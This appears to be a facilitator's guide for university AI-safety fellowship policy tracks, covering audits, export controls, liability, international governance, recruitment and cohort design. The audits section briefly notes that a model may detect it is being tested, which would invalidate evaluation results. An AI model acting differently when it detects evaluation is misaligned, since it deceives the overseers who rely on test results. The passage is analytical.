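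Pairs who finish early can look at the same term in the whistleblower part of SB 53. That part counts unauthorised access to model weights if it causes property damage, while the reporting duty requires death or bodily injury. Copying the broader wording into the reporting duty would cover some thefts of weights, but not the attack on Hugging Face, which didn't depend on stolen weights.

### Audits and evaluations

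An evaluation tests a model, whereas an audit usually checks whether a company has done what it promised or what the law requires. Fellows often confuse the two, and so do some professionals. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as requiring safety audits "of frontier AI models", but the statute requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and disclosure, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass.

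Evaluators include the developer's own staff, outside groups such as METR, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Their access limits what they can learn. A tester who can only send questions to the public version sees how the model and its safeguards behave together. One with a version that lacks the safeguards can find out what the model itself can do, and one with access to the weights can also retrain it or study its internals. None of this shows whether staff ignored a warning, so auditors need documents and interviews.

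Under the Illinois law, a large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor must know about frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

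A passed evaluation proves little by itself. Suppose a tester gives a model 300 chances to help with a cyberattack and it never does. If its true rate of helping were 1 per cent, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. But if people make a million similar requests, a model with a rate just under 1 per cent would help nearly 10,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which is not true if the model detects that it is being tested.

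Some critics conclude that audits are worse than nothing, because a company chooses and pays its auditor and can then advertise the result. Financial audits have the same weakness, but regulators have kept them and added rules on independence. A more ambitious answer is to change who has to prove what. Abungu spends a separate week on that question and includes a paper on safety cases, in which the developer presents a structured argument that its system is safe enough for a particular use. A test result is then one piece of evidence for that argument, and a reviewer can ask what is missing.

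As of late 2026, no American state yet has an outside audit requirement in effect. Earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a broader move from self-reporting to verification. That is plausible, though one state's requirement is weak evidence of a trend.

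For the exercise, the facilitator invents half a page of audit findings, for example that a company "substantially complied", missed one internal review and let the auditor read its test results on site. Each fellow then has 20 minutes to write a briefing of about 200 words for an official at the Illinois agency. The first sentence gives the recommendation, and the rest covers what the audit established, what it left open and what the official should do next. Many fellows will probably tell the official to demand the full report. The official can ask for access, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details, so the advice has to work without the redacted material.

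### Compute governance and export controls

Governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms. Advanced chips are physical objects that officials can count, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for training, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced designs. In MIT's *AI Governance & Liability* session, fellows are asked to explain how this control can be used to see who is training large models, decide who gets computing power, and enforce other rules.

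Under American export controls, an exporter needs a licence to send chips to certain countries if the chips exceed technical limits, such as a limit on processing speed. The rules also cover some chips made abroad with American technology. Controls on chip-making machines, which the Netherlands and Japan have also adopted, are meant to stop China from making its own replacements for the chips it can't buy. Officials also have to catch smugglers and front companies, and decide what to do about customers who rent the same chips through a data centre in a third country.

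The evidence on how well chip export controls have worked against China is mixed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that restrictions on advanced chips were a bigger problem for the company than money. Chinese manufacturers have had to make advanced chips with older machines, which raises costs and limits output. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models.

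V3 is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first American rules of October 2022, and the United States didn't restrict it until a year later. DeepSeek's success shows that the first limits left useful chips on sale and that good engineering can compensate for some restrictions. It doesn't show what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited access to better chips, which nobody can observe directly.

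AISST's fellows debate whether export controls have worked. Before a debate like this, the facilitator should have the cohort choose a goal to judge the controls against. Delaying China's largest training runs by a year may help a government that wants time for safety work, but it could disappoint one that hoped to keep advanced AI from the Chinese military altogether.

Abungu assigns Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* as a core reading on compute. Toner argues that once one company can build a dangerous capability, others can soon build it more cheaply. Stopping its spread would require controls on more and more ordinary computing, which would be intrusive and would probably still fail. She would rather use the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability to prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software.

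Supporters of controls can accept much of this argument and answer that chip limits lengthen the gap. That reply is convincing only if someone uses the extra time. Chip controls also do little about models that people can already download, so they work better for limiting large training runs than for preventing everyday misuse.

American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. The Trump administration withdrew the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme in May 2025. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that spring, allowed them again in the summer, and in January 2026 moved the more powerful H200 to case-by-case review. A reading that describes steadily tighter controls is out of date, and the facilitator should check the Commerce Department's current rule before the meeting.

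Arguing both sides works well for teaching export controls. The facilitator describes an invented application to sell 5,000 chips to a Chinese cloud company that serves hospitals and also rents computing power to an AI developer. Half the cohort argues for approval and half for refusal. After 15 minutes they swap, and nobody may repeat a point the other side has already made. Finally, each fellow decides the case as a licensing officer and may add one condition that an inspector could check.

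### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful. Under negligence, an injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the damage. Under strict liability, they don't have to show that the company was careless.

Abungu illustrates negligence with a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. It was easy to see what reasonable care required because the correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website. With a frontier model, experts may disagree about what a careful developer would have done,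 and the company holds the best evidence.

Strict liability avoids that argument and gives the company a reason to use safety measures that a court would not have known to require. But it can make a developer pay for harm that a customer was in a better position to prevent, and it may discourage useful products. Fellows who know tort law can help the others, particularly with causation, which a claimant has to prove under either rule.

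Neither rule deals well with a catastrophe. A company can't pay for damage far greater than its assets, so it has little financial reason to worry about the excess. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller accident that reveals a risk of something much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company had risked.

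Invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that for every unpayable catastrophe costing $100 billion there are 100 payable accidents costing $10 million each.

Extra charge per accident = $100 billion ÷ 100 = $1 billion

The company would then pay $1.01 billion per accident, including the ordinary compensation. Over 100 accidents it would pay $101 billion, which equals the total harm from the accidents and the catastrophe.

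Suppose a safety measure costs $500 million and would prevent a tenth of both kinds of harm. Under ordinary strict liability, the company would save $100 million by avoiding ten accidents at $10 million each, so it wouldn't pay for the measure. With the extra charge, it would save $10.1 billion, so it would pay for the measure, as it would if it had to bear the whole cost of its risks.

The proposal depends heavily on the ratio, which nobody can measure because no such catastrophe has happened.

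| Payable accidents per catastrophe | Extra charge per accident |
|---|---|
| 10 | $10 billion |
| 100 | $1 billion |
| 1,000 | $100 million |

Two juries with honest but different estimates could set damages a hundred times apart. Weil's supporters can rightly answer that regulators have to make a similar guess when they decide how much safety to require, but a regulator can revise a rule for everyone, while a jury decides one case.

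The charge can also reward the wrong precautions. Suppose the company fixes the faults behind half of its smaller accidents but does nothing about the risk of catastrophe. If the charge stays at $1 billion per accident, the company would pay half as much in extra charges for the same risk. To keep the total the same, the court would have to raise the charge to $2 billion, and it would need to know that the risk hadn't changed. If a catastrophe comes without any smaller accidents first, the company pays nothing in advance.

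A single punitive award could bankrupt a smaller developer, so Weil also suggests compulsory insurance. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, but the example needs an award of 100 times. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Legislators could change some of these rules but can't simply overrule a constitutional limit. Weil's proposal is therefore more useful in a fellowship for explaining the incentive problem than for predicting what a court would do next year.

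The new state laws mostly leave existing liability rules unchanged. Individuals can't sue over violations of New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws, and only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under California's SB 53. The duties in SB 53 also don't limit remedies under existing law, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary claim. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. The EU's revised product liability directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

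For the exercise, each pair gets a different row of the table and has two minutes to explain its charge to a judge. The facilitator then announces that the company has halved its visible accidents. The pairs recalculate, then do the harder part, which is to say what evidence would convince them that the company deserves a lower bill. Fellows who dislike arithmetic can work on the evidence question.

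### International governance

The European Union already has binding rules for many companies outside its borders. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Providers whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate and reduce the risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and made its first formal requests to developers three weeks later. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

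The Commission can fine these providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, far more than any of the American state laws allows. Abungu assigns articles 91 and 92, which let the Commission demand documents and, in some circumstances, conduct its own evaluation of a model. These powers are worth comparing with the Illinois audit, where the developer chooses the auditor.

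Rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Facilitators should take the dates from the consolidated law, because many summaries still use the original ones.

China has regulated particular uses of AI instead of passing one general law. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. The 2023 measures don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, whereas SB 53 covers some risks from internal use. China's national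 framework on AI safety discusses loss of control, so it would be wrong to tell fellows that the Chinese government cares only about censorship. In July 2025 China also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

No treaty yet limits the training of frontier models. Under a verified agreement, states would set a limit, such as a maximum amount of training compute, and declare their large data centres and stocks of chips. Inspectors would check the declarations against sales records, electricity use and site visits, and perhaps against data from equipment that records what the chips are doing. The parties would also have to decide in advance how to respond to a violation. A pause would need the same arrangements and a condition for ending it.

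Sceptics reply that states would cheat, because AI could bring military and economic advantages and a training run is easier to disguise than a missile silo. Better algorithms would also let a cheating state do more with fewer chips. Supporters answer that inspectors only need to find large violations before they change the balance of power, and that the biggest data centres are hard to hide. This is a reasonable answer for runs that need tens of thousands of chips, but it gets weaker as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls.

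A power map is a good exercise for teaching international governance, and Northwestern's group included it among its topics in winter 2026. Fellows choose one decision, such as stopping a particular training run in China or the United States. They write down who could legally order it, who has the information to know the run is happening, who could refuse or delay, and what each of them wants. Someone has to name a legal power, a contract or another source of influence for every arrow on the map, which usually leads fellows to move the UN away from the centre quite quickly.

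A cohort new to the method can practise on SB 53 first. The California State Assembly committee's analysis records support from Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety organisations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. Fellows who drew industry as a single box will have to split it.

### Where sessions go wrong

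Policy sessions easily turn into summaries of the news. Someone describes the latest hack, lawsuit or speech, others add what they have read, and nobody has to decide anything. The facilitator can allow five minutes to discuss the event and then ask which clause, licence or budget should change in response.

Another common mistake is to treat one country's law as the default. AISST frames its questions on China and export controls around American policy. This makes sense at Harvard, but it can leave a Chinese or Kenyan fellow discussing their own country as a problem for the US government. Abungu includes an optional reading on why countries in the global South need to care about advanced AI, but acknowledges that the seminar will refer most often to the United States and the EU. A facilitator can ask fellows to answer the week's question again as an official in another country. For example,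 an Indian minister may reasonably see export controls as a limit on India's access to chips.

Groups also debate goals without asking who could carry out the policy. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state's Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Both have to be ready for a law that takes effect on 1 January. A fellow who wants the office to inspect every new model should have to say how many inspectors it would need, where they would come from and which companies they would visit first.

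## Recruiting and grouping students from law, policy and international relations

Questions about inspectors and legal powers are easier to answer when someone in the cohort has worked in government or studied administrative law. Groups can only recruit such people if they apply, and most groups publish very little about their applicants. The best figures come from Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, which released a breakdown for both of its fellowships in 2025–26.

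| | Policy, autumn | Technical, autumn | Policy, spring | Technical, spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 94 | 150 | 27 | 88 |
| Undergraduates | 19 (20%) | 67 (45%) | 15 (56%) | 50 (57%) |
| Master's students | 29 (31%) | 34 (23%) | 7 (26%) | 29 (33%) |
| PhD students | 8 (9%) | 20 (13%) | 2 (7%) | 6 (7%) |
| Non-students | 38 (40%) | 29 (19%) | 3 (11%) | 3 (3%) |
| Accepted | about 22 (23%) | about 58 (39%) | 21 (78%) | 68 (77%) |
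| Accepted for online cohorts | 17 | 30 | 10 | 18 |

In autumn, undergraduates made up a far smaller share of applicants to the policy track than to the technical track, while the share of non-students was about twice as large. This may be because a working lawyer can apply for a policy fellowship without knowing any machine learning, and because undergraduates at an engineering university think of the technical track first.

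However, the difference in undergraduates had disappeared by spring. The number of non-students also fell, from 38 to 3 in the policy track and from 29 to 3 in the technical track. Such a large drop in both tracks suggests that the organisers changed where they advertised or whom they invited, though they don't explain it. One autumn's figures are not enough to conclude that policy tracks naturally attract older people.

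The low acceptance rate in autumn was mostly due to a shortage of places. The policy track accepted 22 of 94 applicants in autumn and 21 of 27 in spring, so its size hardly changed. The organisers write that they missed several great applicants in autumn because they lacked capacity. At the spring acceptance rate, the autumn track would have had about 73 fellows, or roughly ten cohorts of seven instead of three.

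In both terms, policy fellows were more likely than technical fellows to be online. Non-students can't account for all of this. Of the 22 autumn policy fellows, 17 were online and only nine were non-students, so at least eight of those online were students. A new policy track may need an online cohort, although Georgia Tech's organisers now prefer to meet in person because it seems easier to keep people engaged that way.

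Georgia Tech is only one university and has no law school, so its balance may not be typical. Yale had the opposite balance in autumn 2025, according to *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* in the Yale Daily News. Yale's AI Policy Initiative, which is separate from its alignment group and aimed especially at students without technical backgrounds, admitted more than 40 fellows. The alignment group received far more applications than it had places and admitted 25.

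### Which subjects they study

Georgia Tech's figures show applicants' level of study but not their discipline, so the 29 master's students who applied for policy in autumn could have been studying public policy, international affairs or computer science. The organisers may well know, because AISI's earlier *AI Safety Fellowship Application* included questions about applicants' majors and degree programmes, but they haven't published the answers.

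Other groups only describe the mix of backgrounds. AISST's fellows come from law, policy and technical subjects, and the group lists Harvard's undergraduate college, its law, government and business schools, and PhD programmes at Harvard and MIT. CAIAC at Columbia uses exactly the same wording as AISST for its fellows' fields, so its list may be copied rather than based on its own fellows. AISST also reports more than 100 applicants, about half of them accepted, but the same sentence was on its page a year earlier, so it isn't a count for any particular term.

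Groups closer to law and policy schools don't publish more precise figures. The Georgetown AI Association runs an eight-week policy fellowship, which it skipped in autumn 2025, but doesn't break down its fellows by subject. *Student Leaders In AI*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, comes closest, with more than 35 participants from ten Harvard schools, but doesn't give the number from each school. Published evidence therefore doesn't show what share of fellows in a typical track come from law or international relations.

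A new group could easily fill this gap by asking applicants for their degree and subject, then publishing the totals for applicants, accepted fellows and people who finished. With small cohorts, it should combine rare subjects so that readers can't identify individuals.

### Routes into law and policy schools

Mailing lists are the easiest place to start. Lucy and Josh found that department newsletters worked better than any other outreach at UBC. At Georgia Tech, Yixiong and Parv got the best return from lists targeted by degree level and major, followed by campus screens and word of mouth. Both accounts rest on organisers' judgement, and Georgia Tech's fellowship was purely technical at the time. Still, a policy school's newsletter reaches the people a governance track is meant for. An organiser from computer science may have to ask a student at the policy school to find out who edits it.

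Professors can forward an invitation too. In *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*, the founder of the George Washington group mentions three AI courses there, including one on AI and great-power relations, that fill up early in registration. Students who couldn't get into such a course are ideal applicants, and the professor is most likely to know who they are.

Many law students already belong to an AI club. Williams (2025), relaying a Reuters report for the legal news site Above the Law, wrote that such clubs are multiplying. Club officers can help recruit members by recommending the fellowship. The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy* lists AISST's fellowship under "Start here", next to a career guide and an offer to meet the association's leaders. It lists research fellowships and government placements further down, so law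 students can see what the introductory programme might lead to.

The wording of advertisements matters when recruiting lawyers because "AI governance" means something else in much of legal practice. *Musings from a lawyer turned AI safety researcher* points out that company lawyers, privacy officers and compliance teams often assess AI risk without having encountered the ideas of AI safety. A law student who hopes to do that work may expect sessions on data protection and vendor contracts. An advertisement could avoid the confusion by opening with a question such as "What should the law require before a company releases its most powerful AI model?", then stating the time commitment and that no coding is required.

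Naming the fields a programme welcomes also helps. CAISH's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* in Cambridge lists civil servants and students of public policy and international studies among those who may apply, and encourages people with unusual backgrounds to do so. This is necessary because people often assume that AI policy requires a technical background, according to Marin Furuyama and Slavina Ancheva, who organised a symposium at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and chaired the school's AI and technology policy caucus. They said they had once assumed so themselves.

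Their symposium in March 2026 drew about 200 people from across Harvard. An event that size is a good place to announce a fellowship, though attending for one day is much easier than committing to eight weeks. AISST also ran speaker series with the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, in autumn 2024 and spring 2025. A research centre can publicise a fellowship to its own mailing list, and its name may reassure students who have never heard of the AI safety group.

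Student groups can also recruit through careers offices, especially to reach students who want to know where a policy fellowship leads. Harvard's careers office advertised the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026), which is for people interested in careers in and around the federal government. Past participants include doctoral students in international relations, law students and members of the US military. A student group can ask the same office to list its fellowship, and can then recommend the workshop to fellows who finish.

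Georgia Tech's organisers recruited policy students through a writing project. When the federal government asked for public comments on its national AI plans, they put out a call for researchers, chose about 12 people and spent about three weeks writing two responses. Yixiong and Parv write that this was the first time they had directly included public policy students and faculty, and that the project grew into a governance working group. Writing a public comment may suit a second-year law student better than an introductory talk, because it uses skills the student already has and produces a public document.

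The founder at George Washington saved time by running the AI policy group inside the local chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, the campus's largest international affairs group, whose president was a friend. The policy group got some funding and the use of the society's newsletter, social media accounts and status as a registered organisation, which saved a good deal of paperwork. But the arrangement probably affects who joins. The national society promotes "strong and principled American leadership", and foreign students, or Americans who disagree with that aim, may not look for an AI reading group there.

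Even with that help, the founder needed a month to announce the group, email dozens of professors and administrators, and recruit a team. That used up about a third of the time available for meetings. The university has roughly 27,000 students and is three blocks from the White House. About 50 students came to at least one event, and 12 signed up for the writing fellowship. The founder advises starting at least a month before term. For law and policy schools, that means getting the notice to newsletter editors before students choose their other commitments.

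### Similar or mixed cohorts

AISST matches people with others of similar backgrounds when their schedules allow. It doesn't say why, but two benefits seem obvious. Law students can discuss the wording of a reporting duty without first covering basics they already know, such as negligence or what a statutory definition does. And a nervous policy student doesn't have to ask what a parameter is in front of engineers.

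The drawback of grouping fellows by discipline is that people with the same training tend to miss the same things. A group of lawyers can spend an evening improving the wording of a reporting requirement without asking whether the agency has anyone to read the reports. International relations students may treat China and the United States as single actors and overlook the companies that own the chips. A facilitator can raise these points, but fellows take them more seriously from another fellow who has worked on the problem.

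Some people who have taught or studied in mixed groups report benefits. *Learnings from AI safety course so far* describes a Harvard class of undergraduates and graduate students from science, engineering, law and other fields. The instructor was learning a lot from discussions with them. Furuyama said that classmates who approached AI through labour rights, election integrity and international development made its challenges seem vaster and more urgent. Both accounts are individual impressions from a selective university.

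At UBC, Lucy and Josh had less success with an open discussion group they ran every two weeks for about six to nine people. Participants' perspectives were so diverse that it was hard to maintain a shared understanding, and Lucy and Josh came to prefer social events. But the group chose its topics from participants' suggestions, so some of the trouble may have come from having no common text. Reading the same four pages just before a discussion gives fellows at least a shared starting point.

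Large differences in seniority may matter more than differences in subject. Nine of Georgia Tech's 22 autumn policy fellows were non-students and five were undergraduates. A first-year student may hesitate to contradict someone who has spent ten years in a ministry, even when the group should question the ministry's view. Having fellows write short answers before the discussion helps, because the facilitator can then ask the student to read theirs first.

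Oxford's group, OAISI, combined the two approaches in early 2025. Its fellows spent three weeks together on the strategic questions about advanced AI. Those who continued joined a technical or governance cohort, based on their background and interests, for three more weeks. Fellows heard each other's questions early and could go into detail later. The disadvantage is that organisers have to form cohorts twice in six weeks, and fellows leave a group they have just got to know.

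Stanford's AI governance course teaches law and non-law students together but gives them different requirements. The non-law students write a philosophy paper and a group policy memo. A fellowship without homework can similarly give students different roles. In the exercise on redrafting SB 53, for instance, law students could write the clause, policy students could estimate how many reports it would produce, and international relations students could say how a foreign developer would respond.

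Nobody seems to have compared single-field and mixed cohorts on the same syllabus, so the choice rests on reasoning and a few impressions. For a general introduction, mixing is probably better, provided each field has at least two students. A lone law student quickly becomes the group's legal adviser, and the others stop thinking about the law for themselves. Two law students will sometimes disagree, which shows the others that the answer isn't obvious. Single-field cohorts make more sense for short tracks on one subject, such as liability.

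### Practical obstacles

Professional schools often have their own timetables, and their students may have clinics, placements or evening classes. A fixed slot excludes some of them without the organisers finding out. Northwestern's governance fellowship met only on Thursdays at 7 pm, for example, so a student with a seminar at that time had no reason to apply. AISST and CAIAC try to fit cohorts around people's schedules, and CAIAC asks for availability on the application form. Offering at least one lunchtime slot would help, as would holding one cohort in the law or policy school if it is far from the engineering buildings.

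Access to buildings can decide who is eligible. CAIAC holds its autumn and spring fellowships on Columbia's campus, where security rules prevent it from accepting anyone without a Columbia affiliation. Working professionals and students from other universities have to wait for the remote summer session. Under the same rule, Georgia Tech would have had to turn away up to 40 per cent of its autumn policy applicants, or put them online. Groups that can afford a room off campus avoid the problem. AISST meets in its own office in Harvard Square and has had fellows from MIT.

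Facilitators with policy experience are scarce. The AI Safety & Governance student group at Northwestern calls experienced facilitators "a real bottleneck" on accepting more people. Student groups often grow out of computer science departments, which makes the shortage worse. Both co-directors quoted in Georgia Tech's April 2026 news story about its group were computer science students. The founder at George Washington, by contrast, felt out of their depth teaching technical subjects.

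Last term's fellows may not supply enough facilitators for this term's cohorts, though organisers often hope they will. Only one participant from UBC's first technical programme wanted to facilitate the next one. OAISI pays its facilitators by the hour and lets them lead only three of the six weeks, which a doctoral student in law is more likely to accept than a whole term. Organisers could also pair a policy student who has never facilitated with an experienced facilitator from the technical track.

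Students from outside the United States face a syllabus that is mostly about American law, which is hard to avoid because many of the largest developers are American. Abungu's seminar also refers mostly to US and EU law, but participants who haven't studied law are told that discussions will focus more on the reasoning behind a rule than on legal technicalities. This helps foreign law students too, because the reason for a reporting duty carries over to another legal system more easily than the technical details do.

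Some foreign students will also bring different questions. Khelil Belkhodja and Ruxanda Renita, who helped to organise the Kennedy School symposium, said that Western cultures often see AI policy in terms of risk, safety and ethics, while Gulf states often treat it as industrial policy. A fellow from the Gulf may reasonably want to know how a country attracts data centres before asking how it should restrain them. The facilitator can use that question in the session on compute.

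AIGS, a Canadian organisation, has tried adding a national course to an international one. Participants take BlueDot's governance course, then study Canada's institutions, its past and current AI measures, and what middle powers can do. The plan is sensible, but AIGS last updated the material in October 2025 and says it has no capacity to keep it current. A student group would find a whole national course even harder to maintain. It would be easier to have a fellow who knows the country choose one local law or consultation document each term.

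Organisers should be frank with foreign law students about careers. The Institute for Law & AI, which many of them will hear about, expects applicants for the American and European law tracks of its *Seasonal Fellowships* to have studied or worked in those legal systems. Sixteen hours of reading about California in a student programme won't meet that requirement. A law student from Nairobi or São Paulo should learn this before planning a summer around one of the Institute's fellowships.

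### Forming three cohorts from 22 people

Suppose a group has accepted 22 people, as Georgia Tech did in autumn, and has three facilitators. It could split them into cohorts of seven, seven and eight, which follows the advice to start each cohort with six to eight people. The subjects and timetables below are invented.

| Subject | Only one possible slot | More than one |
|---|---|---|
| Law (6) | 4 on Tuesday lunchtime | 2 on Tuesday lunchtime or Thursday evening |
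| Public policy (7) | 3 on Wednesday evening | 4 on either evening |
| International relations (4) | 2 on Thursday evening | 2 on either evening |
| Computer science (5) | 1 on Tuesday lunchtime | 4 at any of the three |

The organiser should first place the ten people who have only one possible slot, because their backgrounds can't affect where they go. The organiser can then assign the other 12 to make the backgrounds within each cohort more similar or more mixed.

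| | Tuesday lunchtime | Wednesday evening | Thursday evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 6 law, 1 computer science | 7 public policy, 1 computer science | 4 international relations, 3 computer science |
| Mixed | 4 law, 3 computer science | 4 public policy, 2 international relations, 2 computer science | 2 law, 3 public policy, 2 international relations |

The similar version leaves one computer science student alone among law students and another alone among policy students. Both would probably spend the term answering technical questions. In the mixed version, everyone has at least one other student from their own field. It is only partly mixed because none of the policy or international relations students can come at lunchtime on Tuesday.

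The organiser can fill some of the gaps when assigning facilitators. If the three facilitators are a public policy student, a law student and a computer science student, the policy student should take the Tuesday group, where nobody else studies policy. The law student should take the Wednesday group, which has no lawyers, and the computer science student should take Thursday's. This goes against the instinct to give the lawyers to the law student, and it works only if the facilitators are free at those times.

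Before announcing the cohorts, the organiser should check the balance of seniority. If one undergraduate is alone among professionals, the organiser should swap people between cohorts who study the same subject and are free at the same times. Everyone should then confirm their slot in writing. If a law student has to leave because their clinic moves to Tuesday lunchtime, the mixed cohort drops to six, which is still enough for a good discussion. The organiser can offer the place to someone on the waiting list until the second meeting.

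## Judging whether a track worked

At the end of term, organisers usually know how many fellows are still coming and whether they enjoyed it, but this is weak evidence of whether the track worked. A track can succeed at keeping fellows to the end, teaching them something, changing their plans or leading them to useful policy work, and fail at the others. For example, a cohort can enjoy eight dinners together and learn very little, while someone who leaves in week three may have gone to work for a state legislator.

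### Staying

The best retention figures come from Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative. In 2025–26 its policy cohorts ended at 85 per cent of their starting size and its technical cohorts at 50 per cent. The organisers call these numbers rough and don't say how many fellows they cover. The group accepted about 43 policy fellows and 126 technical fellows that year, so a reader can estimate the uncertainty by assuming that all of them started:

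Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share who stayed and n is the number who started.

| | Assumed starters | Stayed | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 43 | 85% | 5.4 points | 74–96% |
| Technical | 126 | 50% | 4.5 points | 41–59% |
| Difference | | 35 points | 7.0 points | 21–49 points |

The formula treats each fellow's decision to leave as independent of the others'. This makes the range too narrow, because a weak facilitator or an awkward time slot can cause a whole cohort to leave. If this doubled the variance, the range for the difference would widen to roughly 15 to 55 points, still well above zero. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the appeal of policy is only one of several other possible explanations.

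The policy cohorts may have been smaller, which makes an absence more noticeable. The organisers now recommend starting technical cohorts with 10 to 12 people, more than they suggest for policy, but they don't give the sizes they used. Selection was also stricter for policy in autumn but about equally strict in spring. The organisers haven't published separate retention figures for each term, which would show whether this mattered.

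Policy fellows were also more likely to have jobs. Non-students made up 28 per cent of policy fellows (12 of 43) and 12 per cent of technical fellows (15 of 126). Someone who gives up an evening after work may have thought harder before applying. The policy reading was probably lighter too. The organisers are moving their curriculum away from technical papers and towards strategy, which suggests they think the papers put people off.

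About 63 per cent of policy fellows met online, compared with 38 per cent of technical fellows. It seems harder to keep people engaged online, so meeting that way should have hurt the policy track more.

A fellow who stays may still have stopped paying attention. Georgia Tech's feedback forms showed that many fellows had stopped turning up or doing the readings, while others were extremely engaged. Recording attendance at each meeting takes a minute and tracks engagement better than a final headcount. Organisers should also send everyone who leaves a one-line message asking why, because finding the material too basic calls for a different response than a change in work shifts.

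### Learning

No student group seems to have published a before-and-after test of what its policy fellows know. Groups publish organisers' impressions and satisfaction ratings, which mostly measure whether people enjoyed the programme. The organiser of the Oxford reading group that used Anderljung's syllabus, for example, thought participants were forming their own views and happy to criticise the readings.

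Written work is better evidence, because outsiders can read it. ENAIS, a European network of AI safety groups, piloted a policy course called Deep Dive for people who had already finished an introduction. Participants had eight main sessions, each with two to four hours of reading beforehand, and then three weeks for a project. ENAIS reports that the pilot led to "novel and insightful student papers". That judgment comes from the people who designed the course, and the participants had volunteered for much more reading than a first-time fellow does. It also lacks a baseline, and some participants may have written just as well before the course.

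### Changing plans

Lucy and Josh are among the few organisers who have published survey answers from the start and end of a programme. At the first and last sessions of UBC's technical introduction, participants anonymously rated, on a scale of one to five, their agreement with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI." The average was 3.41 at the first session (22 answers) and 3.69 at the last (16 answers), and the median was 3.5 both times.

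The founders didn't publish the spread of the answers, but a standard deviation of about 1 is typical for a five-point scale. If the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, the standard error of the change is:

√(1 ÷ 22 + 1 ÷ 16) ≈ 0.33

The change of 0.28 is smaller than its standard error. The 95 per cent range runs from a fall of about 0.4 to a rise of about 0.9, so the survey results are consistent with the programme having no effect.

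The average could have risen without anyone changing their opinion. The averages imply that the 22 first answers added up to 75 and the 16 last answers to 59. If the same 16 people gave the same answers both times, the six who were missing at the end would have averaged 16 ÷ 6, or about 2.7. This is quite plausible, because less committed people are the most likely to leave. The founders couldn't rule it out because the answers were anonymous, so they couldn't match each person's first and last answers.

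Josh had hoped that hearing strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect many students' careers, and he sees the result as evidence against that. As a facilitator, he also didn't get the impression that people were changing their plans. He suggests reasons such as fierce competition for few jobs, the lack of any significant AI safety organisation in Vancouver, and financial or family pressure. A policy student in a city far from the capital may face similar obstacles.

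A policy track should adapt the question, because a fellow whom the track inspired to enforce privacy law would have to disagree with UBC's statement.

Higher agreement isn't always better, either. One participant in the Oxford reading group stopped prioritising AI governance as a career after concluding that they weren't an exceptional fit. The organiser counted this as a success, which is reasonable if the participant learned what the work involves and compared it with something they would do better. But if organisers count both joining and leaving the field as successes, no career choice can count as a failure. A fairer test is whether fellows can give a well-informed reason for their choice, and organisers should decide what counts as well-informed before they see the answers.

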